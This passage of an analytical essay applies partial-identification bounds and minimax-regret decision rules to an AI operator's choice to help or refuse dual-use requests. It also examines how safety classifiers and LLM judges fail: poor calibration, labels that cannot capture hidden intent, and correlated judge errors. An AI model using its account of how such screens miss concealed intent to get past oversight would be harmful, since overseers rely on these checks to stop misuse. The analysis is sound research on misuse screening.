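Manski replies that no general principle supports this. Data can be missing at random given a short list of variables and stop being so when the list gets longer. Economists became suspicious of the assumption that data are missing at random through their work on wages. People take a job only if it pays more than the least they would accept, so the wages researchers observe are not typical of the wages offered. People's choices determine which data are missing, and those choices depend on the wages offered, which are what researchers want to know.

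Senders with bad intentions hide their purpose, which is one of the main reasons cases end up unresolved. Recording more variables will not help within a request class, because all the senders in it already look identical to the system. So the difference between a resolvable case and an unresolvable one was due either to chance or to something the system did not record.

The reason a case is unresolved matters. If the investigators picked cases by lottery and ran out of time, the unopened cases are missing at random and can be left out of the estimate. If they opened a case and gave up after a week's work, the sender may have been covering their tracks. An audit report that puts both kinds of case under "unresolved" omits useful information. In the running example, suppose that 2,000 of the 3,000 unresolved cases were left unopened by lottery and the investigators gave up on the other 1,000.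 They opened 98,000 cases in all and confirmed misuse in 200 of them. The rate among opened cases is therefore between 200 and 1,200 in 98,000, or about 0.20% to 1.22%, and the operator can extend that range to the whole class because the lottery decided which cases were opened. The interval still contains 1%, but it is a third as wide as before.

Dominitz and Manski report that machine-learning researchers mostly delete incomplete cases, reweight the data or fill in artificial values, all of which rely on data being missing at random. They found no published work in the field that used weaker assumptions to get a range. Mansouri's paper, which appeared a few months after the latest version of theirs, takes that approach, so the habit may be changing. Manski blames the preference for exact answers on incentives, since scientists are rewarded for strong findings and the public wants simple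 analyses that lead to unequivocal recommendations. People who run AI systems have a similar incentive, because a filter compares a single number with its threshold and an interval is awkward to show on a dashboard.

The bounds allow for all 3,000 unresolved senders being criminals. Nobody seriously believes this, so an obvious objection is that the bounds are too cautious. Dominitz and Manski partly agree, since they call it nihilism to ignore credible information. But they think analysis without any assumptions is appropriate when researchers understand little about why the data are missing. The objection is also much weaker once the operator works out how many of the 3,000 would have to be malicious to change the decision.

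### The share that would change the decision

Setting p equal to the break-even rate p* and solving for m₀ gives the critical share of malicious senders among the unresolved cases:

m₀ = (p* − m₁r)/(1 − r).

In the example this is (1% − 0.2%)/3%, or about 26.7%. The misuse rate is above 1% only if more than 800 of the 3,000 unresolved senders meant harm. Investigators who have read the files can sensibly debate whether that is plausible, but they could hardly debate the value of an abstract parameter such as Γ.

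People's answers may depend on how the question is worded, though. A critical share of 26.7% corresponds to odds of 4 to 11, which is 176 times the odds among the resolved cases. If people were told that the unresolved senders' odds of being malicious would have to be 176 times those of the resolved senders, most would probably call this absurd and say the system should help. If they were told that just over a quarter of the people investigators could not clear would have to be malicious, they might hesitate. The two statements are equivalent, but the second seems the better guide. The odds among the resolved cases are tiny mainly because of 96,800 easy clearances, which have little bearing on the hard cases.

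The critical share also depends on the values the operator chose for b and h. If the operator gives victims' losses double weight, the break-even rate falls to about 0.5% and the critical share to about 10%. People who disagree about whether to help may therefore disagree about the unresolved senders, the harm, or both, and they can use the formula to find out which.

More evidence can tighten the bound. For election polls, Dominitz and Manski suggest following up with people who did not respond and comparing the polls with the eventual results, to learn how much respondents and nonrespondents tend to differ. They warn that past differences are a guide only if conditions stay stable. An operator could likewise assign its best investigators to a batch of unresolved cases. If every case they resolved cleared the sender, they would need to resolve 2,200 to bring the upper bound down to 1%. If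 a tenth of those senders turned out to be malicious, they would need to resolve nearly 2,450. Investigating a random sample of the 3,000 cases would take far less work, with some sampling error, but this would help only if the extra effort resolved the cases in the sample.

An operator should choose carefully which unresolved cases to investigate. Mansouri ranks hidden outcomes by how much ambiguity each would remove relative to its cost. In an experiment with loans whose repayment was known but masked, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity about large errors, compared with 16% when the same number were recovered at random. The ranking helps because some outcomes affect the measure more than others. Within a request class, every unresolved case adds equally to the width of the interval, so to narrow it the operator should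 start with the cases that are cheapest to resolve. Across classes, it should concentrate on those whose interval contains the break-even rate, because further investigation of the others would not change the response.

### Published figures

AI companies publish figures that look like misuse rates. One appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October in preparation for selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026)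 reports that the amendment repeats the estimate and gives total revenue of $33.242 billion for the period, so these customers paid about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

Taking 5% to 7% as an interval for p and comparing it with a break-even rate of 1% does not show that Claude should refuse questions about software flaws, for several reasons.

The estimate covers violations of Anthropic's commercial terms as well as its usage policies, so it can include people who mean no harm. A company that resells access without permission may have thousands of honest customers. The venom researchers whom Anthropic banned for using Claude from unsupported regions may have been developing medicines, as most of them stated. The estimate also leaves out anyone who asks an innocent-looking question and uses the answer to break into a hospital's computers, unless Anthropic finds out.

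A share of revenue also differs from a share of requests or people. If 10,000 customers each pay $20 a month and one reseller pays $12,800, the reseller is 0.01% of the customers but provides 6% of the revenue. Revenue can also understate harm, since a single request that costs a few cents may do more damage than a million others. The estimate counts revenue from the customers concerned, not just from their offending requests, and those customers may have used Claude mostly for ordinary work.

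The estimate also depends on detection. Anthropic expanded its detection systems in August and September and warned that the figure may change as it uncovers activity it had missed. It also said that some users may return through replacement accounts. The upper end of the 5% to 7% range does not account for users the company has not caught, so the range is not a pair of bounds in Manski's sense.

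Counts of banned accounts have the same weakness, because the confirmed share is p times c and a count of bans cannot separate the two. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 for breaches of its rules, including its usage policy and its rules on supported regions. If the next figure is twice as high, the number of malicious users may have doubled, or Anthropic may have become twice as good at catching them.

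The operator needs p for a particular request class, and even a perfectly accurate company-wide misuse rate would not provide it. An overall rate of 1% could include a rate of 0.001% among people who want help with a cover letter and 30% among people who want help disguising the origin of a phishing email. To bound p, outsiders would need to know how many requests in each class the company confirmed as misuse, how many it cleared, and how many it could not resolve.

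## Choosing a response when the bounds do not settle the matter

If an audit shows only that the misuse rate p is between 0.2% and 3.2%, the gain from helping is also uncertain. With b = 1 and h = 99, the gain per request is 1 − 100p. The highest possible gain, U, is 0.8, at a misuse rate of 0.2%, and the lowest, L, is −2.2, at a rate of 3.2%.

If L and U are both positive, the system should help, and if both are negative, it should refuse. Almost all decision theorists accept the underlying principle, *dominance*, which rules out an option if another is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. Cui (2021) compares several decision criteria in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* and notes that a person's attitude to risk makes no difference once the sign of the gain is known.

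In the running example, L is negative and U is positive, so neither response dominates. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting". The operator has to pick a criterion, and the main candidates are expected value, maximin and minimax regret.

### Expected value

The oldest criterion dates from the 1700s. The operator assigns a probability to each possible misuse rate, calculates the average gain from helping, and helps if it is positive. Statisticians call these probabilities a *prior*. The gain falls linearly as the misuse rate p rises, so only the prior's mean matters, and the operator should help if it is below 1%. If the operator expects a tenth of the 3,000 unresolved senders to be malicious, the mean is 0.5% and the operator should help, for an expected gain of 0.5 per request.

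An operator with good grounds for that expectation needs no other criterion. Without such grounds, it might use a default prior that treats all the possibilities as equally likely, but the result then depends on how it describes them. Suppose one analyst, not knowing the misuse rate, treats every rate from 0.2% to 3.2% as equally likely. The mean is 1.7%, helping loses 0.7 per request on average, and the system should refuse. A second analyst, who knows no more than the first, treats every detection rate from 6.25% to 100%, the range in this example, as equally likely. The mean misuse rate is then about 0.59%, helping gains 0.41 per request on average, and the system should help.

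### Maximin

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, studied the minimax criterion, which makes the largest possible loss as small as possible, for people who have no prior. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, quotes Wald's judgement that minimax "seems, in general, to be a reasonable solution" in this situation. In terms of welfare, this is maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. Helping everyone could lose 2.2 per request and refusing everyone scores 0 whatever the truth, so an operator using maximin refuses everyone. It would not help only some of the senders either, because any amount of help makes the worst case worse.

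This criterion ignores what honest senders lose. If h were 39 instead of 99, the gain from helping would lie between −0.28 and 0.92, and the operator would still refuse. It would refuse even if it could lose at most 0.01 by helping. In *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity*, D’Adamo (2021) applied two versions of maximin to data from a US study of subsidised job training, and both produced a policy of enrolling nobody.

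Maximin also depends on how the operator scores outcomes. Suppose the operator scores refusing a malicious sender at h and helping that sender at 0, which leaves the break-even rate unchanged. Helping everyone now scores 1 − p, or 0.968 at worst, and refusing everyone scores 99p, or 0.198 at worst. An operator using maximin to choose between these two policies would therefore help everyone, although neither the senders nor the value of helping them has changed.

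*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes the same problem in energy planning. Britain may or may not convert home heating to hydrogen, and the conversion would be expensive however many power stations the planners build. A planner who tries to minimise the highest total cost will let that expense influence how many power stations to build.

Ellsberg was arguing against Leonard Savage's view that a rational person's bets always reveal probabilities. Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and objected that in some cases no amount of relevant evidence would change a maximin decision. Manski later showed that this happens with data from randomised medical trials, where a doctor who follows maximin makes the same choice whatever the results.

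### Minimax regret

In 1951, Savage suggested comparing each option with the best one available in the same circumstances. Losses that are the same for every option then cancel out. Hydrogen pipes therefore no longer affect the number of power stations, and the choice of baseline for refusals does not matter.

Suppose the system helps with a share t of the requests, chosen at random, and refuses the rest. If the true gain is U, it should have helped with every request, and its regret is (1 − t)U per request. If the true gain is L, it should have refused every request, and its regret is −tL per request. For any true gain in between, the regret is no larger than the greater of these two, so the operator can ignore those values.

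If everyone has to get the same response, t is either 1 or 0. Helping everyone has a maximum regret of −L and refusing everyone has a maximum regret of U, so the operator should help when

U ≥ −L.

In the example, the two figures are 2.2 for helping and 0.8 for refusing, so the system should refuse.

The condition U ≥ −L holds exactly when the midpoint between L and U is at least zero. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives an equivalent rule, which is to add the two bounds on a treatment's effect and treat if the sum is positive. Because the gain is linear in p, the operator can also apply the rule by helping if the midpoint of the interval for p is no higher than the break-even rate. Here the midpoint is 1.7% and the break-even rate is 1%, so the system should refuse. If h were 39, the break-even rate would be 2.5%, and the system should help, whereas maximin would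 have it refuse.

A *fractional rule*, which gives different responses to fixed shares of identical requests, can do better. As t rises, the regret from refusing too many honest senders falls and the regret from helping too many malicious ones rises. The larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

(1 − t)U = −tL,

so that

t = U/(U − L),

and the maximum regret is

−LU/(U − L).

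With U = 0.8 and L = −2.2, the system should help 26.7% of the senders (0.8/3), and the maximum regret is 0.587 (1.76/3).

| Policy | Gain if p is 0.2% | Gain if p is 3.2% | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 0.8 | −2.2 | 2.2 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Help 26.7% | 0.213 | −0.587 | 0.587 |

The 26.7% is also the critical share from the audit, which is the share of unresolved senders who would have to be malicious before refusing becomes the better response. The two figures agree because both measure how far along the interval from 0.2% to 3.2% the break-even rate lies. The closer the break-even rate is to the upper end, the more senders the system should help.

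*Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) compares regret to the compensation a policymaker would owe people for every wrong decision. The maximum regret is then the most the policymaker could owe. For 1,000 requests, it would be 2,200 for helping everyone, 800 for refusing everyone and 587 for the fractional rule.

Manski published the formula for the share in 2009, for a planner who assigns treatments to a population. Gupta's *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) applies it to a problem closer to refusals, in which a company has to infer what users want from the actions of their AI agents. Two customers' agents book the same hotel, one because the customer values quiet and the other because the customer has a meeting nearby. The bookings do not show whether the hotel should invest in soundproofing or in transport links. If the advantage of one investment over the other lies between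 −0.3 and 0.5, choosing it with a probability of 62.5% reduces the maximum regret from 0.3 to about 0.19. Gupta does not recommend that companies make costly commitments by lottery. The approach suits an AI operator better, since it answers the same request thousands of times and can divide its responses between the options, although a sender who gets a refusal can ask again.

Mixing may also protect the operator from manipulation. According to *Identification Design* (2025), someone who controls the evidence a regret minimiser sees can manipulate its decision if it must choose a single treatment, but not if it can mix treatments. The paper also notes that policymakers do not typically randomise.

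### Weighing errors by their cost

Philosophers of science call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Heather Douglas (2000) illustrated it with tests of whether dioxins harm animals. Too many false positives lead to overregulation and too many false negatives to underregulation, so a scientist who sets the standard of proof has to consider the consequences of each error.

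Manski proposes regret as a measure of inductive risk because it is the probability of an error multiplied by the loss the error causes. Under the fractional rule, regret is 0.587 whether p is 3.2% or 0.2%. At 3.2%, the system makes the wrong choice for 26.7% of requests, with a loss of 2.2 each. At 0.2%, it makes the wrong choice for 73.3%, with a loss of 0.8 each.

Medical trials usually allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one and a 10% to 20% chance of rejecting one that is better. Manski objects that these percentages do not depend on how much patients would lose from either error. An AI company would make the same mistake if it let its filter block 5% of honest senders in every class of request, whether about pathogens or passwords.

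Manski also criticises philosophers for assuming that a scientist must either accept or reject a hypothesis. The operator in the example can act on the whole interval without declaring the class safe or dangerous.

### When the harm is catastrophic

Minimizing maximum regret can still mean refusing almost everyone when the possible harm is mass death and the benefit is convenience. Suppose a class has b = 1 and h = 1,000,000, and the operator has confirmed no misuse but can show only that at most one sender in 1,000 means harm. The gain from helping lies between about −999 and 1. Helping everyone has a maximum regret of 999, and refusing everyone has a maximum regret of 1. The best fractional rule helps one sender in 1,000, which lowers the maximum regret only from 1 to 0.999. The operator might as well refuse everyone, as it would under maximin.

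When the lower bound on p is zero, the fractional rule is to help a share of senders equal to the break-even rate divided by the upper bound. If the operator could somehow show that at most two senders in a million meant harm, a system following this rule would help about half of all senders.

That last result should make an operator uneasy, because all three criteria, as applied here, use expected losses. Losses from ordinary theft average out over thousands of requests, but the loss from a single catastrophe does not. An operator who thinks that one disaster with a million victims is worse than a million separate crimes should include that judgement in h, because minimax regret does not account for it.

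### Bounds that cover several classes

Sometimes an operator knows more about several classes together than about any one of them. Suppose an audit covers two equally common classes, questions about browser flaws and questions about router flaws, and reports only that their average misuse rate is exactly 1%. With b = 1 and h = 99, the rate in either class could be anywhere from 0% to 2%, so the gain from helping could be anywhere from −1 to 1. But the two gains always add up to zero. If the rate is 0.4% for browsers, it must be 1.6% for routers, and the gains are 0.6 and −0.6.

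When the two classes are considered together, any policy that helps the same share of both has a net gain of zero, however the misuse is divided. The best policy in hindsight helps one class and refuses the other, which gains at most 1 on half of the requests, or 0.5 per request. Every policy that treats the classes alike therefore has a maximum regret of 0.5, so helping half the senders is no better than helping everyone or nobody. Helping one class and refusing the other has a maximum regret of 1, because the operator may pick the wrong class. If the operator looked at each class separately, helping half the senders would seem to reduce maximum regret to 0.5, from 1 for helping everyone or refusing everyone.

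If the average misuse rate were 0.9%, applying the formula to each class separately would lead to a clear mistake. The gain in each class would lie between −0.8 and 1, so under the formula the system would help 55.6% of the senders in both classes, for an average gain of about 0.056 per request. Helping everyone would gain an average of 0.1 per request however the misuse was divided between the classes, so the formula's policy would be dominated.

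The separate calculations are safe when the truth about one class does not limit what can be true of another, a condition that D'Adamo calls a *rectangular* identified set. Even then, dividing a population more finely does not always improve decisions. Cui constructs an example in which a treatment benefits two groups and a planner must pick one response for each. The planner correctly treats everyone when using bounds for the whole population, but wrongly leaves one group untreated when using separate bounds for each group.

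### The effect of an unused option

Minimax regret has an odd property that critics have attacked since the 1950s. Adding an option can change the decision even if nobody chooses the new option. Suppose there are two possible states of the world and a decision maker has to pick a single option:

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Maximum regret without C | Maximum regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
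| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 12 | n/a | 10 |

When only A and B are available, A has the smaller maximum regret. Adding C raises the best payoff in state 2 from 5 to 12. A now falls short by 12 in that state and B by only 7, so B has the smallest maximum regret. The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious defect because he felt that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that maximin does not have this problem, since adding or removing options does not change how it ranks the rest.

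Adding an option that the operator rejects can also change its choice from refusing to helping. Suppose the system could act as an agent that finds the software flaw and writes the code to deal with it, which would raise b to 3 and h to 197. The gain from this fuller help would be 2.6 at the lowest possible misuse rate and −3.4 at the highest. Its maximum regret is 3.4, so an operator limited to one response would not choose it. But adding it raises the maximum regret of refusing everyone from 0.8 to 2.6, while that of ordinary help stays at 2.2, so the operator switches from refusing to ordinary help.

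This makes minimax regret open to manipulation. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the best in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable new option. This matters in practice because the operator of Britain's electricity grid has used the criterion, under the name "least worst regret", to decide which network projects to start each year. A firm could submit a second project solely to get its preferred one chosen.

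Manski accepts that the property exists but denies that it is a defect in itself. He asks whether it reduces welfare and observes that when the minimax-regret choice is unique, no other option dominates it. The economist Amartya Sen argued more generally that one cannot judge a criterion by such axioms without considering the context of the decision.

The agent example gives some support to this defence. If the system could fix the flaw, refusing everyone would forgo 2.6 per request when misuse is rare, and an operator that counted only 0.8 would underestimate how much its caution might forgo. Adding an option also has no effect unless that option is strictly the best in some possible state. *Maximin Safety* (2015) concludes that minimax regret is therefore immune to the *decoy effect*, in which a plainly inferior product makes a similar one look more attractive.

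The defence is weaker when the list of options is in dispute. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) discusses reasons to leave out plans the decision maker could not carry out and opportunities that have passed. An operator that has disabled the agent should not count the agent's benefits when it calculates the regret of refusing. It should also settle the list before it sees which response each version leads to, and preferably not leave the drafting to a team that wants a particular answer.

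### Can an operator do without a prior?

Anderson and Zachary also prove that, under mild conditions, any regret-based rule without this menu dependence amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. An operator who wants to judge options by their regret, but doesn't want unused options to affect the choice, therefore has to choose as though it had a prior.

Many Bayesians think the system should have had a prior from the start. Savage gave their best-known argument in 1954, three years after his paper on regret. He showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as though maximising expected utility. The statistician James Berger held that the correct approach is to take what one knows as given and average over what one does not know. He considered the use of minimax in actual decisions "definitely suspect".

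A Bayesian can also object that the fractional rule makes little sense as an expression of belief. Someone with a prior would accept helping 26.7% of the senders only if the prior's mean was exactly 1%. At any other mean, helping everyone or helping nobody would be better. If h fell to 39, the rule would have the system help 76.7% of the senders, which fits only a mean of 2.5%. But the damage each malicious sender does is not evidence of how many there are. Anderson and Zachary also construct a case with three options and three scenarios in which no probabilities would justify the minimax-regret choice.

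Someone who uses minimax regret can accept all of this, because the rule is not meant to express a belief about p. It sets the share of senders the system helps so that neither of the two possible errors causes too large a loss. When h falls, helping a malicious sender does less harm, so the rule allows the system to do it more often.

Manski's main reply to Berger is that many decision makers have no credible prior. Bayesians have proposed default priors for such people but do not agree on which to use. The choice affects the decision, as it did for the two analysts who started from the misuse rate and the detection rate. Manski adds that some choices, such as how to collect the data, must be made before there are any data to take as given.

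Minimax regret can also be derived from axioms. The economist Jörg Stoye has published eight axioms that together imply it. They replace Chernoff's requirement with weaker ones, including the condition that adding an option cannot affect the choice among the existing ones unless the new option is strictly the best in some state. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on Stoye's work and uses a similar condition. People who disagree about the criteria will mostly disagree about these axioms too, so the theorems show what each side is committed to without settling which is right.

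A more practical objection to minimax regret is that it depends entirely on the ends of the interval. The operator avoids stating probabilities but has to decide what is possible, and Anderson and Zachary warn that this can be just as arbitrary. In the running example, only the misuse rates of 0.2% and 3.2% affect the result. When a stricter audit team clears fewer senders and the upper bound rises to 40%, the share the system should help drops from 26.7% to 2%, although nobody has found any more misuse. Opocher notes that the theory's worst cases are often implausible in practice, and suggests recalculating them from what is still possible after the data are collected.

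Minimax regret still seems the best of the three criteria for an operator that has valid bounds but no defensible prior. Under maximin, the system can refuse thousands of honest people to avoid a trivial loss, and with a default prior, changing the units can reverse the decision. Minimax regret requires the operator to defend its bounds, and investigators can gather evidence about those. If they show, for example, that the malicious share is at most 20 percentage points higher among unresolved cases than among resolved ones, the upper bound falls to 0.81%, and the system should help under any of the three criteria.

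## Comparing the rule with a point-estimate classifier

A point-estimate classifier estimates the probability that a request is harmful as a single number, without bounds. If that number exceeds a threshold, the classifier triggers a refusal or a milder fallback.

To train a point-estimate classifier, developers collect prompts, label each as safe or harmful, and adjust a model until it gives high probabilities to the right labels. They can then *calibrate* it so that, for example, about 20% of the prompts it scores at 20% are labelled harmful. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant that the developers choose using labelled prompts they kept out of training. Finally, they set the threshold, which should be the break-even rate of 1% when b = 1 and h = 99, provided that the score equals the misuse rate.

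Many classifiers are poorly calibrated even to their own labels. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderators, cites an audit that found nine guard models (classifiers built to screen prompts) overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) points out that a guard can rank prompts well around its threshold and still give unreliable probabilities. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the most accurate guards in its tests, had this fault. Developers can find and often repair such faults by comparing scores with labels, but the repaired scores still won't measure the probability of harmful intent if the labels record something else.

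### What the labels record

Annotators would presumably label the question about making fire without matches as safe. A well-calibrated classifier would then score it close to zero, whether one sender in a million or one in ten plans to burn evidence.

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tried to include intent in the labels. They took prompts from an existing safety dataset, WildGuardMix, and kept the difficult ones, which three small classifiers together gave a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. Six university students read these prompts, wrote a sentence about what the user was trying to achieve, and rated the harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to safe or harmful. The students produced 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts, at a median of 57 seconds each.

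The students saw only the prompt, and under the guidelines, they had to avoid "assumptions about the user's true motivation beyond what the text supports". This is sensible for labelling text, but it means the camper and the criminal would get the same label. The students also disagreed fairly often. On prompts that more than one of them rated, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their verdicts matched the original WildGuardMix labels for only 72% of prompts. One request, for an insult aimed at someone with a hairy back, was rated completely harmful, which may be a fair verdict on the text but is weak evidence that anyone got hurt.

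Training on these annotations improved the classifiers. Ferrao and colleagues report F1 scores, which rise when a classifier catches more of the prompts labelled harmful and raises fewer false alarms. On two validation sets, a model trained to write out the intent before its verdict scored 0.750, while one trained to give only the verdict scored 0.668. The best version was trained by trial and error and rewarded when its verdict was correct and another language model judged its stated intent faithful to the student's. It averaged 0.836 on five public benchmarks. A version that also wrote out the intent but was rewarded only for its verdict and format averaged 0.818. GPT-5.4, without special training, scored 0.815, and the best existing guard scored 0.809.

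The intent-trained models detected more cover stories and flagged fewer harmless prompts that contained alarming words. About 30% of the simplest intent-trained model's errors remained under all the more elaborate training methods, and dual-use requests were common among these errors.

All these scores measure agreement with labels based on the text of a prompt, and the benchmarks do not record what any sender went on to do. Better labels of this kind do improve the classifier. When the researchers kept the prompts and the training method fixed but replaced WildGuardMix's labels with the students', F1 rose from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding the students' descriptions of intent raised it to 0.822. But even a better classifier cannot distinguish between senders who write the same prompt.

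*The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review of AI-based measurement in economics, calls a concept *U-measurable* if someone can establish it from the unstructured data, U, without outside information. Whether a prompt asks for code that exploits a software flaw is U-measurable, but whether the sender will use the code to rob someone is not. Similarly, nobody can tell from a coarse satellite image which crop is growing in a field, so somebody has to visit the field. An AI operator usually has no comparable way to check what the sender will do.

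Benchmark scores also depend on what share of the prompts are harmful. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. If half the prompts are harmful, about 94% of those it flags will be harmful. If only 1% of real requests are harmful, the figure drops to about 14%. Ferrao and colleagues chose their prompts for difficulty and say that they do not represent ordinary traffic, so the prompts can't be used to estimate a misuse rate.

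### The same audit, two decisions

In the running example, the classifier has better labels than these. Suppose the operator trains it on the 97,000 requests that investigators resolved, using the investigators' verdicts as labels. All the requests look identical, so the classifier gives each the same score, 200/97,000, or about 0.206%. Using that figure for the whole class assumes that the unresolved cases are missing at random. Since 0.206% is below the break-even rate of 1%, the system helps everyone.

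Dominitz and Manski call this *plug-in prediction*, in which the decision maker estimates a probability from data and then acts as if the estimate were accurate. The classifier's maximum regret is 2.2, the same as for helping everyone, compared with 0.587 for the fractional rule.

The size of the gap depends on the harm, h. The next table keeps the audit and the benefit, b = 1, unchanged.

| Harm, h | Break-even rate | Classifier's response | Classifier's maximum regret | Share helped under the fractional rule | Fractional rule's maximum regret |
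|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | Help everyone | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 39 | 2.5% | Help everyone | 0.28 | 76.7% | 0.21 |
| 99 | 1% | Help everyone | 2.2 | 26.7% | 0.59 |
| 199 | 0.5% | Help everyone | 5.4 | 10% | 0.54 |
| 399 | 0.25% | Help everyone | 11.8 | 1.7% | 0.20 |
| 999 | 0.1% | Refuse everyone | 0 | 0% | 0 |

As the harm grows, the fractional rule helps fewer people, while the classifier keeps helping everyone until the break-even rate falls below 0.206%, then refuses everyone. The classifier's maximum regret is largest just before that point, when its estimate is barely below the break-even rate and the possible harm is already severe.

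Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem, because a filter that lets every request through is right about 99.8% of the resolved cases, the only ones available for a test. Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, objects to the general practice of treating accuracy in test samples as a guide to decisions. The estimate also depends on which cases the developers have. If they had trained the classifier only on requests that an earlier filter flagged, a fifth of which were misuse, it would refuse everyone.

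However, the classifier does better than the fractional rule when the true misuse rate is below 1%, meaning that fewer than 800 of the 3,000 unresolved senders meant harm. Someone who has read the files and thinks 800 is implausibly high has a good reason to prefer the classifier's answer. But that reason is an assumption about the unresolved cases, and the operator can state it and use it to tighten the bounds instead of relying on the classifier's much stronger, unstated assumption.

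### When the classifier does as well or better

If the bounds lie entirely on one side of the break-even rate, any estimate inside them leads to the right response. For example, if the operator can defend the 20-point cap on the unresolved cases, both methods help everyone, and the classifier's excessive precision does no harm. But this is guaranteed only if the estimate falls inside the bounds. A classifier trained on readers' verdicts might score a blunt question about a software flaw at 60% and refuse everyone who asks it.

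An operator with a well-founded prior should also prefer a single probability. If past investigations give it good reason to expect that a tenth of the unresolved senders are malicious, helping everyone gains 0.5 per request on average, while the fractional rule gains about 0.13. The operator would lose more than two thirds of the benefit by using the fractional rule to guard against a misuse rate of 3.2%.

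Good outcome data can provide such a probability. Dell and Rambachan show that researchers can correct even a badly biased model's average prediction if they know the truth for a random sample of cases. They subtract the model's average error in the sample from its average prediction for everyone. Suppose a classifier's scores average 3% across many request classes, and in a random sample with known intent they are 2.4 percentage points too high on average. The corrected misuse rate is 0.6%, with some sampling error. A more accurate classifier reduces that error, but the estimate is valid because the sample is random. The operator would have to establish the intent of everyone in the sample, including the people who hide it.

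A classifier's greatest advantage is that it can tell requests apart. Operators will often group together requests that are not quite identical. Suppose, contrary to the running example, that the 100,000 questions differed in some detail and a classifier sorted them into two groups:

| Group | Requests | Confirmed misuse | Unresolved | Misuse rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 90,000 | 20 | 700 | 0.02% to 0.8% | Help |
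| High scores | 10,000 | 180 | 2,300 | 1.8% to 24.8% | Refuse |

The totals are the same as before, but each interval now lies on one side of 1%. The system can help 90% of senders with no regret in either group and no assumption about the unresolved cases. The scores do not have to be calibrated, since the operator uses them only to sort the requests and gets the misuse rates from the audit. Sorting requests this way seems a better use of a good intent classifier than comparing its score directly with a threshold.

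### Can several judges recover the truth?

Operators can also ask several models to judge each request. Under certain conditions, they can then work out how often each judge is wrong without knowing any sender's true intent. Dell and Rambachan trace this result to work by Kruskal in 1977 and by Dawid and Skene in 1979. It requires at least three judges whose errors are *conditionally independent*. This means that among senders with the same intent, a mistake by one judge does not make a mistake by another more or less likely. Each judge must also flag malicious senders more often than honest ones.

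Three judges that each answer yes or no can produce eight combinations of verdicts. Their frequencies must add up to 1, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the misuse rate and, for each judge, the rates at which it flags malicious and honest senders. With two judges, there would be three independent frequencies and five unknowns.

The method works because independent errors cannot make judges agree more often than chance. Any extra agreement must come from the truth they are all detecting. If d is the difference between a judge's two flagging rates, the covariance between the verdicts of judges 1 and 2 is

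p(1 − p)d₁d₂.

Within a request class, however, d is zero. A judge that reads the same text and account history for the camper and the criminal must flag both at the same rate, so its verdicts contain no information about p. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), which builds an estimator from several imperfect measurements, requires a difference of this kind to stay away from zero. Dell and Rambachan consider this condition mild when the concept is concrete and well defined. That is fair for what a text asks for, but hidden intent does not meet the condition.

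Across classes, the wording varies and the judges can be informative, but their errors are no longer independent. Suppose that 5% of requests have suspicious wording. Each of three judges flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest, and their errors are independent among requests with the same kind of wording. The method will estimate that 5% of senders are malicious and that each judge catches 90% of them. It will give the same estimates whether all or none of the suspiciously worded requests came from malicious senders, because it measures how common the wording is.

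In *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, Ogut and Yin (2026) find a similar limit for traits that vary by degree, using scores that rate how exposed different jobs are to AI. If every score distorts the trait in the same way, a researcher cannot tell from the data whether the scores are distorted or the trait is defined differently. Likewise, judges that all treat intent as "how bad the text looks" have changed the definition of intent, and adding more such judges will not correct it.

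### How much judges share their errors

Models also share mistakes because they have similar designs and overlapping training data. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five open models with two styles of prompt each, on choosing the better of two responses. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.21. The number of independent judges who would provide as much information as n correlated ones is

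n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which comes to about 3.5 for these ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even larger loss. Its nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

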